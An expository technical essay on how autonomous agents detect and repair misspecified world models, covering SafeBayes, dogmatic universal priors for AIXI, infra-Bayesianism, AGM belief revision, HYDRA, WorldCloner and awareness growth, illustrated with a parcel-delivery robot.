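A wrong model can do harm, even though Berk's theorem may suggest that the agent at least ends up with the best hypothesis it has. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) give an example in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. They generate each data point by tossing a fair coin. On heads, they pick *x* at random between −1 and 1 and set *y* to zero plus random noise. On tails, they set both *x* and *y* to exactly zero. The learner tries to predict *y* from *x* with polynomial curves of degree up to 50, and it assumes the noise has the same spread everywhere.

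The best curve is the flat line *y* = 0. It is closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it belongs to the simplest model, which has substantial prior probability. Given 100 data points, however, the posterior favours wiggly curves that predict badly. In the main experiments, which use many separate inputs instead of powers of *x*, the posterior shifts to increasingly complex models as the sample grows. This happens because half of the data lies exactly on the correct line. When Grünwald and van Ommen train the same learner on only the other points, it does very well.

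This happens because the learner predicts with an average over many curves, which can behave in ways that no single curve in the model can. Roughly speaking, if the curves agree near zero and disagree elsewhere, the average's predictions are tightly concentrated near zero and spread out elsewhere, as the real noise is. The average therefore gives the data a higher probability than the flat line does, so conditioning favours it even though its predictions are further from the actual values of *y*. Someone who cares only about the probability given to the data has no reason to object.

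Their repair is to raise the likelihood to a power *η*, called the learning rate:

$$P_\eta(h \mid e) \propto P(h)\,P(e \mid h)^{\eta}$$

A rate of 1 gives ordinary conditioning, and a rate of 0 means the agent never learns. Their algorithm, SafeBayes, chooses *η* from the data by testing how well the beliefs produced by each rate predict each new point from the earlier ones. It chose about 0.4 for the polynomial example and predicted very well. Across their experiments, it did much better than ordinary conditioning when the model was wrong and hardly worse when the model was right. Treating *η* as one more unknown and learning it by conditioning did not work nearly as well.

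This caution would delay the parcel robot's switch away from the corridor. At *η* = 0.4, each trip counts as four tenths of a trip. If the robot starts from Beta(1, 9) and finds the corridor blocked on 6 of 10 trips, its mean is 3.4/14, or about 0.24, so it stays in the corridor. When the corridor is blocked 60% of the time, the robot now needs 17 trips to switch, compared with 7 before. It still ends up believing in a constant rate of 60%, because the learning rate changes how fast the agent moves among its hypotheses but doesn't add new ones. Jewson also notes that no single learning rate can generally give the right amount of uncertainty about every parameter. Grünwald and van Ommen leave open how often real data cause the problem in their example.

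### A prior over every computable environment

A designer could try to avoid excluding the truth by excluding almost nothing. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior over every computer program that could generate the observations. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, give the version for an agent that acts. A universal mixture predicts observations *e*, given actions *a*, by averaging over all computable environments *ν*:

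$$\xi(e \mid a) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\,\nu(e \mid a), \qquad w_\nu > 0$$

One common choice of weight is 2<sup>−*K*(*ν*)</sup>, where *K*(*ν*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that identifies the environment *ν*. An environment that needs ten more bits than another gets about a thousandth of its weight. "Blocked in the morning, clear in the afternoon" can be written as a short program, so a robot with this prior and a clock could find the pattern after relatively few trips in each part of the day.

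The guarantee for pure prediction is strong. If a program can generate a sequence of zeros and ones without randomness, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest program that does so. That length depends on the programming language, but the choice of language changes the number of errors only by a constant.

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, receives its goal as a stream of rewards and uses a universal mixture to choose the actions with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so it serves as a theoretical ideal. Leike and Hutter show that even this ideal agent's behavior depends heavily on which universal mixture it uses as its prior. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then for any computable policy *π* and any small number *ε*, there is a universal mixture under which AIXI follows *π* for as long as it expects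 *π* to earn more than *ε* on average.

For the proof, they take an ordinary universal mixture *ξ* and construct an environment *ν* that behaves exactly like *ξ* while the agent follows *π*, but gives a reward of zero forever once the agent departs from it. The new prior is

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Suppose that *π* is "always use the corridor" and *ε* is 0.1. The agent gives *ν* a probability of 1/1.1, or about 91%. It therefore expects to earn at most 0.09 by leaving the corridor, because it believes there is a 91% chance of earning nothing. If it expects the corridor to earn 0.4, it stays there, even if the yard would really earn 0.7. Experience in the corridor never changes the odds between *ν* and *ξ*, because both make the same predictions there. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior.

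If the true environment is computable, it has positive probability under this prior, so realizability holds, but the agent still fails. Its predictions about the policy it follows become accurate, but it never learns what would have happened under other policies. Leike and Hutter extend this problem from AIXI to Bayesian agents generally, except when every mistake in the environment is reversible and the agent looks further and further ahead.

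Leike and Hutter agree with the objection that the dogmatic prior is an unnatural choice, but nobody has found a satisfactory test of which programming languages are natural. With *ε* = 0.1, the language behind this prior can run any program from the ordinary language with only four extra bits. A designer who requires that programs translate between languages with few extra bits still has to pick one language as the standard.

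An agent can escape a dogmatic prior by exploring more than its beliefs recommend. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts as if it were true. Another method, BayesExp, guarantees that the agent's average performance will approach the best still available to it, whatever language defines the prior. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because an agent in an inescapable trap is also doing the best still available. BayesExp also requires the agent to take actions it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

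### Sets of probabilities and worst cases

A designer can instead write hypotheses that leave parts of the environment unspecified. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* proposes this approach, called infra-Bayesianism, to address the failure of realizability. Each hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions for each action, and the environment may follow any of them, even switching between rounds in response to the agent. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the movement of objects fairly well, but people's behaviour fits only a broad set of probabilities and may depend on how the robot treated them earlier.

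The agent judges an action by its worst case. The value of a hypothesis *h* is the best reward that the agent can guarantee if *h* is true:

$$V_h = \max_{x}\ \min_{P \in h(x)} E_P[r]$$

Here *x* is an action, *h*(*x*) is the set of distributions that *h* allows for it, and *r* is the reward. For the parcel robot, one hypothesis is that anything might happen in the corridor. This is true, but the corridor takes 12 minutes in the worst case, so the best time the robot can guarantee is 5 minutes, by using the yard. If the robot has a clock, another hypothesis could be that the corridor is clear in the afternoon and that anything might happen there in the morning. This is also true, and it lets the robot guarantee an average of 3.8 minutes. Neither hypothesis requires the designers to have a correct model of the supplier.

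The agent still has to learn which hypotheses are true. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies this for bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown results. An agent's regret over *T* rounds is *T* times the value of the true hypothesis, minus the agent's expected total reward. For certain classes of hypotheses, regret grows roughly as √*T*, so over a hundred times as many rounds, the average shortfall per round is about ten times smaller. If several hypotheses are true, the agent does at least about as well as the most favourable of them guarantees. A robot with both hypotheses about the corridor would therefore approach 3.8 minutes, as Appel and Kosoy's analysis implies.

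Such learning can require an impractical amount of computation, and Appel and Kosoy's general method is not efficient. Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient learner for a special case in which rewards are linear and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the expected outcome must satisfy. In a simpler version of their learner, the agent repeats one option for a block of rounds and averages the outcomes. If the average falls outside the range the agent thought possible, the agent widens that range. They also show that several small generalizations of the special case are NP-hard, so they almost certainly have no efficient solution.

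Infra-Bayesianism weakens the realizability assumption but does not remove it, since at least one of the partial hypotheses must be true. It also guarantees no more than the worst-case outcome. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small infra-Bayesian agent and measured how much reward it gives up by being cautious. The agent chooses between two options, one that gives a reward of 1 with a probability of 0.7 and another that does so with a probability of 0.3, without knowing at first which is which. In a risky world, the better option also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world and prepares for the worst. The Bayesian agents in the table always choose the option with the highest expected reward.

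| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Regret here is the loss compared with an agent that knows the true world. The infra-Bayesian agent does better only when its rival has a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution leads to high regret. Each choice of the worse option adds 0.4 to regret there, so a regret of 39.6 is equivalent to choosing it 99 times. In another experiment, the agent knows only that one option gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other between 0.4 and 0.8. It picks the second and never switches, even if the first repeatedly gives more reward. Aryal and colleagues defend this by arguing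 that an adversary might be using the first option as bait. That concern is reasonable in a market or a war, but less so with a pallet supplier.

### Revising beliefs without conditioning

Some researchers question whether an agent should always revise its beliefs by conditioning. In *Reflective Bayesianism*, Abram Demski imagines an observer of a fair coin who considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads one third of the time or two thirds of the time. Like the thermostat with the fan, the observer will swing between them forever. It would do better to keep treating the two as equally likely, because their average prediction would then be heads half the time. It would do better still to add the hypothesis that the coin is fair. Conditioning permits neither change, so a Bayesian who understands the situation has a reason to stop conditioning.

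Demski's argument also applies to universal priors. On this view, it makes more sense to treat Solomonoff's method as a search for the best computable way to predict the world than to assume that the world is itself computable. It is more plausible to assume only that a best computable predictor exists, but the coin example shows that there may not be one.

An agent can also improve its beliefs by thinking, without observing anything new about the world. Suppose a task depends on the prime factors of a large number. An agent that hasn't worked them out can reasonably expect a factoring program's answer to be more accurate than its own guess, and can adopt that answer. Ordinary conditioning doesn't account for this, because it assumes that the agent has already drawn every logical consequence of what it knows, which no machine with limited time can do.

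Another departure from conditioning is to correct the agent's calibration, or how well its stated probabilities match what happens. If a robot keeps predicting a 10% chance of a block and meets one on 60% of trips, it can raise its predictions even if no hypothesis in its space gives the higher figure. This would help the robot whose designers had ruled out anything above 20%. Calibration guarantees only that nobody could improve the agent's decisions just by making it uniformly more or less cautious. Demski warns that calibration may be computationally hard to achieve in general, and the essay gives no general rule for choosing among the departures from conditioning.

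A calibrated agent can also miss an obvious pattern. If a sequence alternates between 0 and 1, an agent that predicts a 50% chance of a 1 every time is perfectly calibrated. The parcel robot is also calibrated when it predicts a 60% chance of a block on every trip, even though the actual rate is 100% in the morning and 0% in the afternoon. Separate tallies for mornings and afternoons would expose the error, but the robot can keep them only if it already distinguishes morning from afternoon.

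## Detecting a failed model and repairing it

*Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (Langley, 2019) divides the task of detecting and fixing a failed model into monitoring, diagnosis and repair. Monitoring compares the agent's observations with its model's predictions. Diagnosis locates the faulty part of the model, and repair changes that part. In one of the paper's examples, an underwater vehicle built for coastal waters enters a region with unfamiliar currents and starts veering to the right. The agent has to notice this, decide whether a cross-current or a misaligned propeller is responsible, and then correct its model of the currents or of the propeller. The paper is a research proposal and contains no experiments.

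### Telling a change from bad luck

Suppose the parcel robot's model gives each trip a 10% chance of an obstruction, and the robot then meets 6 obstructions in 10 trips. If the trips are independent, the probability of 6 or more is

$$\sum_{k=6}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,0.1^{k}\,0.9^{10-k}\approx 0.00015$$

or about 1 in 6,800. This is a reason to doubt the 10% figure, but it doesn't point to a better one. For that, the robot has to compare the model with a rival. The likelihood ratio of a 60% rate against a 10% rate is

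$$\frac{0.6^{6}\times 0.4^{4}}{0.1^{6}\times 0.9^{4}}\approx 1{,}820$$

The odds that the rate has changed depend on both the ratio and how probable the robot considered such a change before the trips. If it had given the change a probability of 1 in 1,000, the odds would now be about 1.8 to 1, a probability of 65%. The ratio also overstates the evidence for a change, because 60% is the rate that best fits these ten trips.

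A robot with a weak prior would move to the yard by conditioning alone, without any test. But a robot that has made a thousand trips has in effect a strong prior, and would need hundreds more trips before conditioning moved it there. An alarm lets it set the old record aside and start again from a weak prior.

Any alarm will sometimes go off by chance. Suppose the robot checks its trips in groups of ten and raises the alarm when the number of obstructions in a group reaches a set threshold. The table gives the average number of trips between false alarms when the true obstruction rate is 10%, and the average number of trips the robot takes to notice a new rate if it begins at the start of a group.

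| Obstructions needed for an alarm | Trips between false alarms | Trips to notice a 60% rate | Trips to notice a 35% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 140 | 10 | 14 |
| 4 | 780 | 11 | 21 |
| 5 | 6,100 | 12 | 40 |
| 6 | 68,000 | 16 | 105 |

A strict threshold hardly delays the discovery of a large change, but it greatly delays the discovery of a small one. The longer delay does little harm here. At a 35% rate, the corridor takes only half a minute longer than the yard on average, so the robot loses less than an hour over 105 trips, about as much as it loses over 16 trips at a 60% rate.

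The robot can do better by updating a running score after every trip. It adds 1.79 (the logarithm of 6) for an obstruction, subtracts 0.81 (the logarithm of 9/4) for a clear trip, and resets the score to zero if it would fall below zero. When 60% of trips are obstructed, the score rises by about 0.75 per trip on average, and when 10% are, it tends to fall. If the alarm goes off at a score of 6.9, false alarms are at least 1,000 trips apart on average, and the robot detects the pallets after about ten trips. Making false alarms ten times rarer requires raising the threshold by 2.3, which delays detection by about three trips.

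On a single trip, the robot may not be able to tell noise, such as a stray ladder, from a real change, such as the first of the supplier's pallets. Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023), in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*, count only a lasting change in the environment as novelty. An agent therefore has to wait to see whether the surprises persist before it can tell the two apart.

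Langley suggests that noisier perception may slow an agent's detection of a change without affecting diagnosis or repair. Expecting no effect on diagnosis or repair seems optimistic, since the agent has to diagnose the fault from the same noisy observations.

An oversensitive monitor can be recognized because the old model soon fits again after each alarm. A monitor that misses changes is harder to detect because the agent's performance drops without an alarm, so someone may have to compare its results with earlier ones. Even that comparison wouldn't help with a robot that always crosses the yard, because the robot would never find out that the corridor had become clear.

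### Finding the faulty part

Several faults can produce the same symptom. The veering vehicle could find out whether a cross-current or a misaligned propeller was responsible by turning round. A current that had pushed it to its right would now push it to its left, while a misaligned propeller would still turn it to the right. Without this test, the vehicle might wrongly conclude that the propeller was misaligned and learn to steer left. That would work until it next turned round, when the current and the steering would both carry it to the left. After a wrong diagnosis, the repaired model often fits the events that prompted the repair but fails under new conditions. Testing the repaired model against the agent's whole recorded history can catch some of these errors early.

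One way to narrow the search is to assume a single cause. Mohan and colleagues justify this with an argument from machine diagnosis. If a machine has 20 parts, each with an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that exactly one has failed is about 17%, compared with 1.6% for exactly two. A single cause can still disturb several readings. If a robot's heading is slightly off, both of its coordinates will be wrong. The argument is weaker for changes in an environment, where one event such as a storm may alter many things at once. Mohan and colleagues also leave out cases in which one fault causes another.

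### Beliefs as sentences

Logicians have studied repair for agents whose beliefs are sentences. Suppose the parcel robot believes that any pallets in the corridor belong to the supplier, that the supplier's pallets are there only in the morning, and that it is now afternoon. It then sees pallets in the corridor. The robot can restore consistency by giving up any one of its three earlier beliefs, and its choice affects what it should do next. If the supplier's hours have changed, it should avoid the corridor in the afternoon too. If its clock is wrong, it should correct the clock and keep its routes. If the pallets are somebody else's, it needs to learn when that person uses the corridor.

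The standard theory of belief change is called AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) describes its three operations. Expansion adds a belief without removing any, contraction removes beliefs, and revision adds a belief while removing whatever conflicts with it. An agent can revise its beliefs by first giving up the negation of the new belief and then adding the new belief.

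AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a set *K* that contains all their logical consequences, and writes *K* \* *φ* for the result of revising by *φ*. Its eight postulates try to capture the idea of changing as little as possible. The main ones require that

- the agent believes *φ* after the revision;
- if *φ* is consistent with *K*, the agent simply adds *φ* and whatever follows from the combination;
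- the new beliefs are consistent unless *φ* contradicts itself;
- logically equivalent sentences have the same effect.

Two further postulates imply that if *ψ* is consistent with *K* \* *φ*, revising *K* by "*φ* and *ψ*" gives the same result as revising it by *φ* and then adding *ψ*.

An agent that satisfies the postulates behaves as if it ranked possible worlds by plausibility. It believes whatever is true in all the top-ranked worlds, and after learning *φ* it believes whatever is true in all the top-ranked of the worlds where *φ* holds. The robot with the pallets would conclude that its clock was wrong if it ranked a wrong clock as more plausible than a change in the supplier's hours. The postulates don't determine this ranking, and Almeida and Casals note that the theory offers little guidance on how to obtain one. They also note that exact revision can require an impractical amount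 of computation, so large systems usually have to approximate it.

Friedman and Halpern, in *Belief Revision*, argue that postulates need to be accompanied by an account of what it means to believe something and how reliable the new information is. Suppose two agents both believe *p* and *q*, but one is more confident of *p* and the other of *q*. If they learn that at least one of the two is false, each should keep the belief it is more confident of. They started with the same set of beliefs, so the right revision must also depend on how strong each belief is, and that strength can change. Under the AGM postulates, hearing *p* again makes no difference to an agent that already believes it, yet the repetition might strengthen *p* enough for it to survive a later conflict with *q*.

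Friedman and Halpern also question the requirement that an agent believe whatever it has just learned. They imagine a scientist who thinks heavy objects fall faster than light ones. She drops a textbook and a novel from the Tower of Pisa and sees them land together. One trial probably won't change her mind, although several might. A robot that accepted every observation as true would revise its model after every sensor error.

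They describe two consistent ways of treating observations. An agent can take them as known facts, as conditioning does when it gives the observed event a probability of 1, or as evidence to weigh against its existing beliefs. If a sensor is unreliable, the agent can take as known only that the sensor gave a certain reading, and then reason about what caused it. This seems better for the parcel robot, which must then again weigh the chance of a change against the chance of noise.

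### When the smallest change is too small

Minimal revision is the most cautious way to revise a plausibility ranking. It moves only the most plausible worlds that fit the new observation to the top and leaves the rest in order. *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (Baccini, Christoff and colleagues, 2025) starts from an earlier finding that minimal revision cannot learn everything that other methods can.

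Their counterexample has three possible worlds and can be applied to the parcel robot. Suppose obstructions occur only in the morning (M), only in the afternoon (A), or in both (B). The robot records obstructions but not clear trips. It initially ranks A as most plausible, then M, then B, but B is true. The table lists the worlds from most to least plausible.

| Latest observation | Minimal revision | Lexicographic revision | Conditioning |
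|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | A, M, B | A, M, B | A, M, B |
| Morning obstruction | M, A, B | M, B, A | M, B |
| Afternoon obstruction | A, M, B | B, A, M | B |
| Morning obstruction | M, A, B | B, M, A | B |

Conditioning here removes every world that conflicts with the observation. Lexicographic revision keeps all the worlds but ranks all that fit the observation above all that don't. Both find the truth after two observations. Minimal revision switches between M and A forever, because it never moves B ahead of a more plausible world that explains the latest obstruction.

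Starting with B at the top would fail if obstructions occurred only in the morning, because each one would also fit B and the robot would never move on to M. No starting order lets minimal revision find the truth in all three worlds.

Baccini and colleagues then show that minimal revision can still learn any problem in which each possible world has some finite set of observations that fits no other world. The agent can start by treating all the worlds as equally plausible. True observations always fit the true world, so it stays among the most plausible worlds, while each rival permanently leaves that group when an observation contradicts it.

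Minimal revision can also succeed when there are finitely many worlds and the agent can observe that something is false as well as that it is true. Suppose the robot records clear trips too, and each half of the day is either always clear or always obstructed. If it starts with M, A and B equally plausible, one morning trip and one afternoon trip will show which is true. But the starting order still matters. From the order in the table, the robot would keep switching between M and A if B were true, because it would never have a clear trip to record.

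These guarantees assume true observations, and some of them fail when some observations are false. Conditioning also has trouble with errors. If M is true but a faulty sensor reports one afternoon obstruction, conditioning permanently rules out M.

No single method of revising beliefs does everything an agent might need. *Iterated belief revision* (Liberatore, 2025) compares methods by which rankings of possible worlds, ordered by plausibility, they can reach. Lexicographic revision can build any ranking from complete ignorance, but it cannot make two worlds equally plausible once it has ranked one above the other. Full meet revision can do this because it treats all worlds as equal except the most plausible ones that fit the new information, but it cannot reverse a whole ranking, as lexicographic revision can. An agent that keeps returning to the same few beliefs, or cannot give up a distinction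 that no longer matters, may therefore need a different revision method more than it needs more data.

### HYDRA and small changes to a planning model

HYDRA, an agent that Mohan and colleagues described in 2023, similarly favors small changes when it revises its model, which is made of equations and numbers. The model describes actions, events and continuous processes separately. In a version of the game Angry Birds, for example, HYDRA can revise the strength of gravity without altering its rule for what happens when a bird hits a block.

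To monitor its model, HYDRA simulates its own plan and compares the predicted states with those it observes. Its general inconsistency score is

$$C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\gamma^{i}\,\lVert s_i-\hat{s}_i\rVert$$

where *s<sub>i</sub>* is the observed state at step *i*, *ŝ<sub>i</sub>* is the predicted state and *n* is the number of steps. The factor *γ* lies between 0 and 1, so that later states count for less, since small errors build up over time. The designers set the alarm threshold by hand for each task. It is 0.009 for balancing a pole on a cart, where the model is accurate. The bird game uses a different score and a threshold of 10, and HYDRA waits until a monitor has exceeded its threshold in more than three episodes in a row.

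HYDRA has two other monitors, which look for unfamiliar objects and unexpected rewards. Mohan and colleagues trained a neural network on about 15,000 examples to predict rewards in ordinary levels of the bird game. They measured how often a random case from a changed level gave a larger prediction error than a random ordinary case, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The result was 0.91 when gravity stopped affecting the birds and 0.87 when butterflies gave nearby pigs extra health, but only 0.53 for a storm that pushed the birds and 0.54 for a new kind of block. The object monitor also missed some changes, such as a new orange bird that it mistook for a familiar red one. That mistake did little harm because HYDRA could still play the level.

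Once HYDRA detects a change, it searches for a repair to its model. Each basic adjustment raises or lowers one number by a fixed step. HYDRA applies the adjustment, simulates the old plan again and calculates how inconsistent the result is with what happened. It first tries repairs with low inconsistency and few adjustments, and stops when the inconsistency falls below the threshold. Allowing every combination of adjustments would make the search enormous, so a focused version changes only one number at a time, assuming a single cause.

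In one experiment, Mohan and colleagues made the cart ten times heavier after the seventh of 30 episodes, and they repeated the trial ten times. They compared HYDRA with the same planner without repair and with a neural network that learned from rewards, which they tested both with learning switched off after training and with learning left on. They report that HYDRA's repairs needed comparatively few interactions with the environment, and that a person can read the repairs as changes to named quantities.

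A readable repair can still be wrong. In HYDRA's model, the cart's mass starts at 1 and changes in steps of 1, so the correct repair, raising it to 10, takes nine steps. The force of a push starts at 10 and also changes in steps of 1, so nine steps reduce it to 1. Making the push one tenth as strong changes the cart's motion in almost exactly the same way as making the cart ten times heavier. The two repairs are also the same size, so HYDRA can't use its preference for small changes to choose between them. Either would work for balancing the pole, but their predictions would differ if something hit the cart.

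Sometimes the agent's plan is at fault. In one altered level of the bird game, if the agent hits the lower pig first, it brings down a platform, and the falling blocks shield the other pig. HYDRA can respond by moving the first task on its list to the end, which solves this level.

The designers also choose which numbers HYDRA may change. If the real cause is not among them, the search may fail to bring the score below the threshold, which at least makes the failure visible. It is worse if changing some other number compensates for the error, because the score will then look acceptable until conditions change again.

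### WorldCloner and retraining in simulation

WorldCloner learns its own rules instead of starting with a model its designers wrote. Balloch, Peng and colleagues tested it in small grid worlds with keys, doors and lava in *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (2023). Each rule has a range of states where it applies, an action and an effect, such as "if the agent is at the door with the yellow key and uses it, the door unlocks."

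WorldCloner can change a rule after a single observation. After an action, it compares the result with its rules. If a rule predicted the right effect, nothing changes. If a rule has the right action and effect but doesn't cover the state, WorldCloner widens the rule's range to include that state. If a rule predicted the wrong effect, WorldCloner removes the state from the rule's range and records the actual effect. If no rule is relevant, it writes a new one.

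Learning stops once the agent performs well and restarts when the same rule fails twice in a row. Repeated failures in the same state can also restart it. This works when an action nearly always has the same effect. It would work badly for the parcel robot, because with a 10% obstruction rate, two obstructions in a row happen by chance about once every 110 trips.

After WorldCloner revises its rules, it still has to learn how to act on them by retraining the neural network that chooses its actions. It uses the revised rules to simulate experience and trains the network on about 60% real and 40% simulated experience. When the simulated share was larger, its performance did not fully recover.

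Balloch and colleagues compared it with two other learners. PPO learns a policy from rewards without a world model. DreamerV2 learns a neural world model and trains its policy entirely on simulated experience. The table shows how many real steps each learner needed after a change to reach 95% of its final performance, averaged over three runs.

| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
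| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Lava becomes harmless | 139,000 | Never adapted | 83,000 |
| Lava becomes deadly | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |

DreamerV2 needed fewer real steps than WorldCloner when the key changed and about the same number when lava became deadly, but it made more than 200 times as many policy updates in both cases. There were also only three runs, and both methods' results varied a good deal. The clearest lesson is that WorldCloner's policy adapted much more slowly than its model. WorldCloner could correct its rule about the key after one observation, but it still took almost a million steps to recover. HYDRA avoids this delay because it plans directly from the repaired model.

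DreamerV2 had not discovered that the lava was harmless even after 2.5 million steps. Its world model still predicted harm, so the policy trained on that model avoided the lava, and the agent never gathered the evidence that would have corrected the model. PPO, which has no world model, discovered the shortcut because its behaviour varied slightly. WorldCloner's success here is therefore partly due to its use of real experience, as well as to its rules. PPO and WorldCloner both took more than 25,000 steps to react.

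*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes the work on WorldCloner, also compares eleven exploration methods. When lava became safe, only some of them ever found the shortcut. NoisyNets, which adds random noise to a network's weights, adapted well both to the new key and to a change in the length of a simulated walker's thighs. The thesis measures speed of adaptation only on runs that succeeded both before and after the change, so a method that often fails can appear fast.

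These results suggest that an explicit rule model is useful when computation is limited, since it requires far fewer policy updates. It helps less when real experience is the main constraint, because a neural world model may need no more experience than a rule model does. Neither model helps an agent that never visits the part of the world that has changed.

### Why neural networks forget or stop learning

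WorldCloner can change one rule and leave the others alone. A neural network usually can't, because each of its weights affects many predictions.

Suppose a simple network predicts the length of a trip by adding a weight shared by both routes to a weight for the chosen route. The shared weight is 1, the corridor's is 1 and the yard's is 4, so the network correctly predicts 2 minutes for the corridor and 5 for the yard. Then the pallets arrive and the corridor's average rises to 8 minutes. If the network trains only on trips through the corridor, gradient descent, the standard training method, splits the 6-minute correction equally between the shared weight and the corridor's weight, raising both to 4. The network now correctly predicts 8 minutes for the corridor, but it also predicts 8 for the yard, where trips still take 5, so its predictions no longer give the robot a reason to prefer the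 yard.

Researchers call this catastrophic interference or catastrophic forgetting. Balloch and colleagues warn that an agent that only continues training after a change may keep little of its earlier model. Mixing old examples into the training helps. With trips across the yard included, the network could learn to predict 8 and 5 minutes correctly. But the old record also contains 2-minute trips through the corridor, and training on those would teach the network something no longer true. The agent must therefore diagnose the change before it can tell which memories to keep using.

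A network can also lose its ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. One cause is a common type of unit that outputs zero whenever its weighted input is negative. If training pushes that input below zero for every example, small changes to the unit's weights no longer affect its output, so training stops changing them and the unit stays inactive. A designer can counter this by resetting a small fraction of the least-used units as training continues, so that some units can still learn.

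Forgetting becomes apparent when old conditions return. If the supplier stopped using the corridor and the robot then did worse than it had before the pallets came, it would probably have lost some knowledge. An agent that is losing plasticity takes longer to recover from each successive change, or recovers less fully, even when the changes are equally difficult.

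## Adding possibilities the agent had not conceived of

HYDRA and WorldCloner repair their models using concepts that those models already contain. The parcel robot needs a new one, the time of day.

When an agent becomes aware of new possibilities, philosophers and economists call it awareness growth. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson count an agent as aware of a possibility if it could take that possibility into account in its present decision without more evidence or reflection. An agent may be unaware of a possibility because it lacks a concept or merely because it is absent-minded. In one of their examples, set in Australia in the 1920s, a conservationist who wants to get rid of an invasive cactus wonders whether a certain moth would eat it, but never considers that the moth might eat native plants instead.

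### What conditioning leaves out

Conditioning on evidence only rescales the prior probabilities an agent already has, so it cannot add a hypothesis the agent had not conceived of. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, break conditioning into two requirements: the agent becomes certain of what it has learned, and its probabilities conditional on what it has learned stay the same. Both requirements assume that the agent could already express what it learned.

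Having no prior is different from having a prior of zero. An agent that gives an event a probability of zero is certain it won't happen and would bet all its money on that. Schipper (2025) notes in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* that an agent unaware of the event has no opinion about whether it will happen.

An agent's awareness can grow by refinement, which splits a possibility it already had, or by expansion, which adds one it had not considered. Adding the concept "time of day" is a refinement for the parcel robot, because it splits both blocked trips and clear ones.

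| | Old model | New model, morning | New model, afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Clear | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

With the new model, the robot takes the yard in the morning and the corridor later, and its average trip falls from 5 minutes to 3.8. (Its goal of quick delivery does not mention pallets or mornings, so here the new concept leaves the goal alone.)

The new concept lets the robot keep separate estimates for morning and afternoon, but the robot must still learn these numbers through ordinary conditioning. At first, it may expect the corridor to be blocked 60% of the time in both. Suppose it gives that estimate the weight of five trips in each half of the day, three of them blocked. If a camera in the corridor then shows six clear afternoons in a row, the estimate for afternoons falls to 3/11, or about 0.27. This is below the threshold of 0.3, so the robot starts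 using the corridor after lunch.

As an example of expansion, suppose a fire door sometimes closes while the robot is in the corridor and traps it there, so the trip takes 30 minutes. The robot's model allowed only for a clear trip of 2 minutes and a blocked trip of 12, so it did not include this possibility.

### Keeping the old ratios

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases in 2013 and called it reverse Bayesianism. When an agent becomes aware of new possibilities, the old ones should keep their probability ratios:

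$$\frac{P^{+}(A)}{P^{+}(B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

Here *P* gives the agent's probabilities before its awareness grows and *P<sup>+</sup>* gives them afterwards. *A* and *B* are any two incompatible possibilities that the agent already considered and gave nonzero probability. If the robot gives the fire door a probability of 0.2, "clear" and "blocked" must share the remaining 0.8 in their old ratio of two to three, so "clear" falls from 0.4 to 0.32 and "blocked" from 0.6 to 0.48. A refinement adds no possibility outside the old ones, so the old probabilities do not change.

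The argument for the rule is that it changes the agent's existing beliefs as little as possible. An agent that learns its categories were too coarse has no obvious reason to revise its beliefs about those categories. For example, adding a fire door to the possibilities it considers seems to have no bearing on whether pallets are more common than clear floors.

The rule does not determine how much probability the new possibility should get, and this is often the number that matters. Suppose the pallets have gone and the corridor is back to being blocked on 10% of trips, with an average of 3 minutes. If the fire door closes on a fraction *x* of trips, the average becomes

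$$3(1-x) + 30x = 3 + 27x$$

which exceeds the yard's 5 minutes once *x* is above about 0.074. A robot that chose 0.01 and a robot that chose 0.2 would both satisfy the rule, and they would take different routes.

New awareness often comes with new evidence. *Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2021) gives the example of a patient who may have disease A, B or C, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. His doctor calls to say that C has turned out to have two variants and that his tests rule out the second. The patient could not have conditioned on this, since he had never heard of the variants. Under Piermont's rule, he divides the old probability of C between the variants and then conditions on the test results. If he divides it evenly, he removes 1/8 and rescales the rest, which gives 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C. A different division would give different numbers, but A would still be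 twice as likely as B, and neither could become less likely than before.

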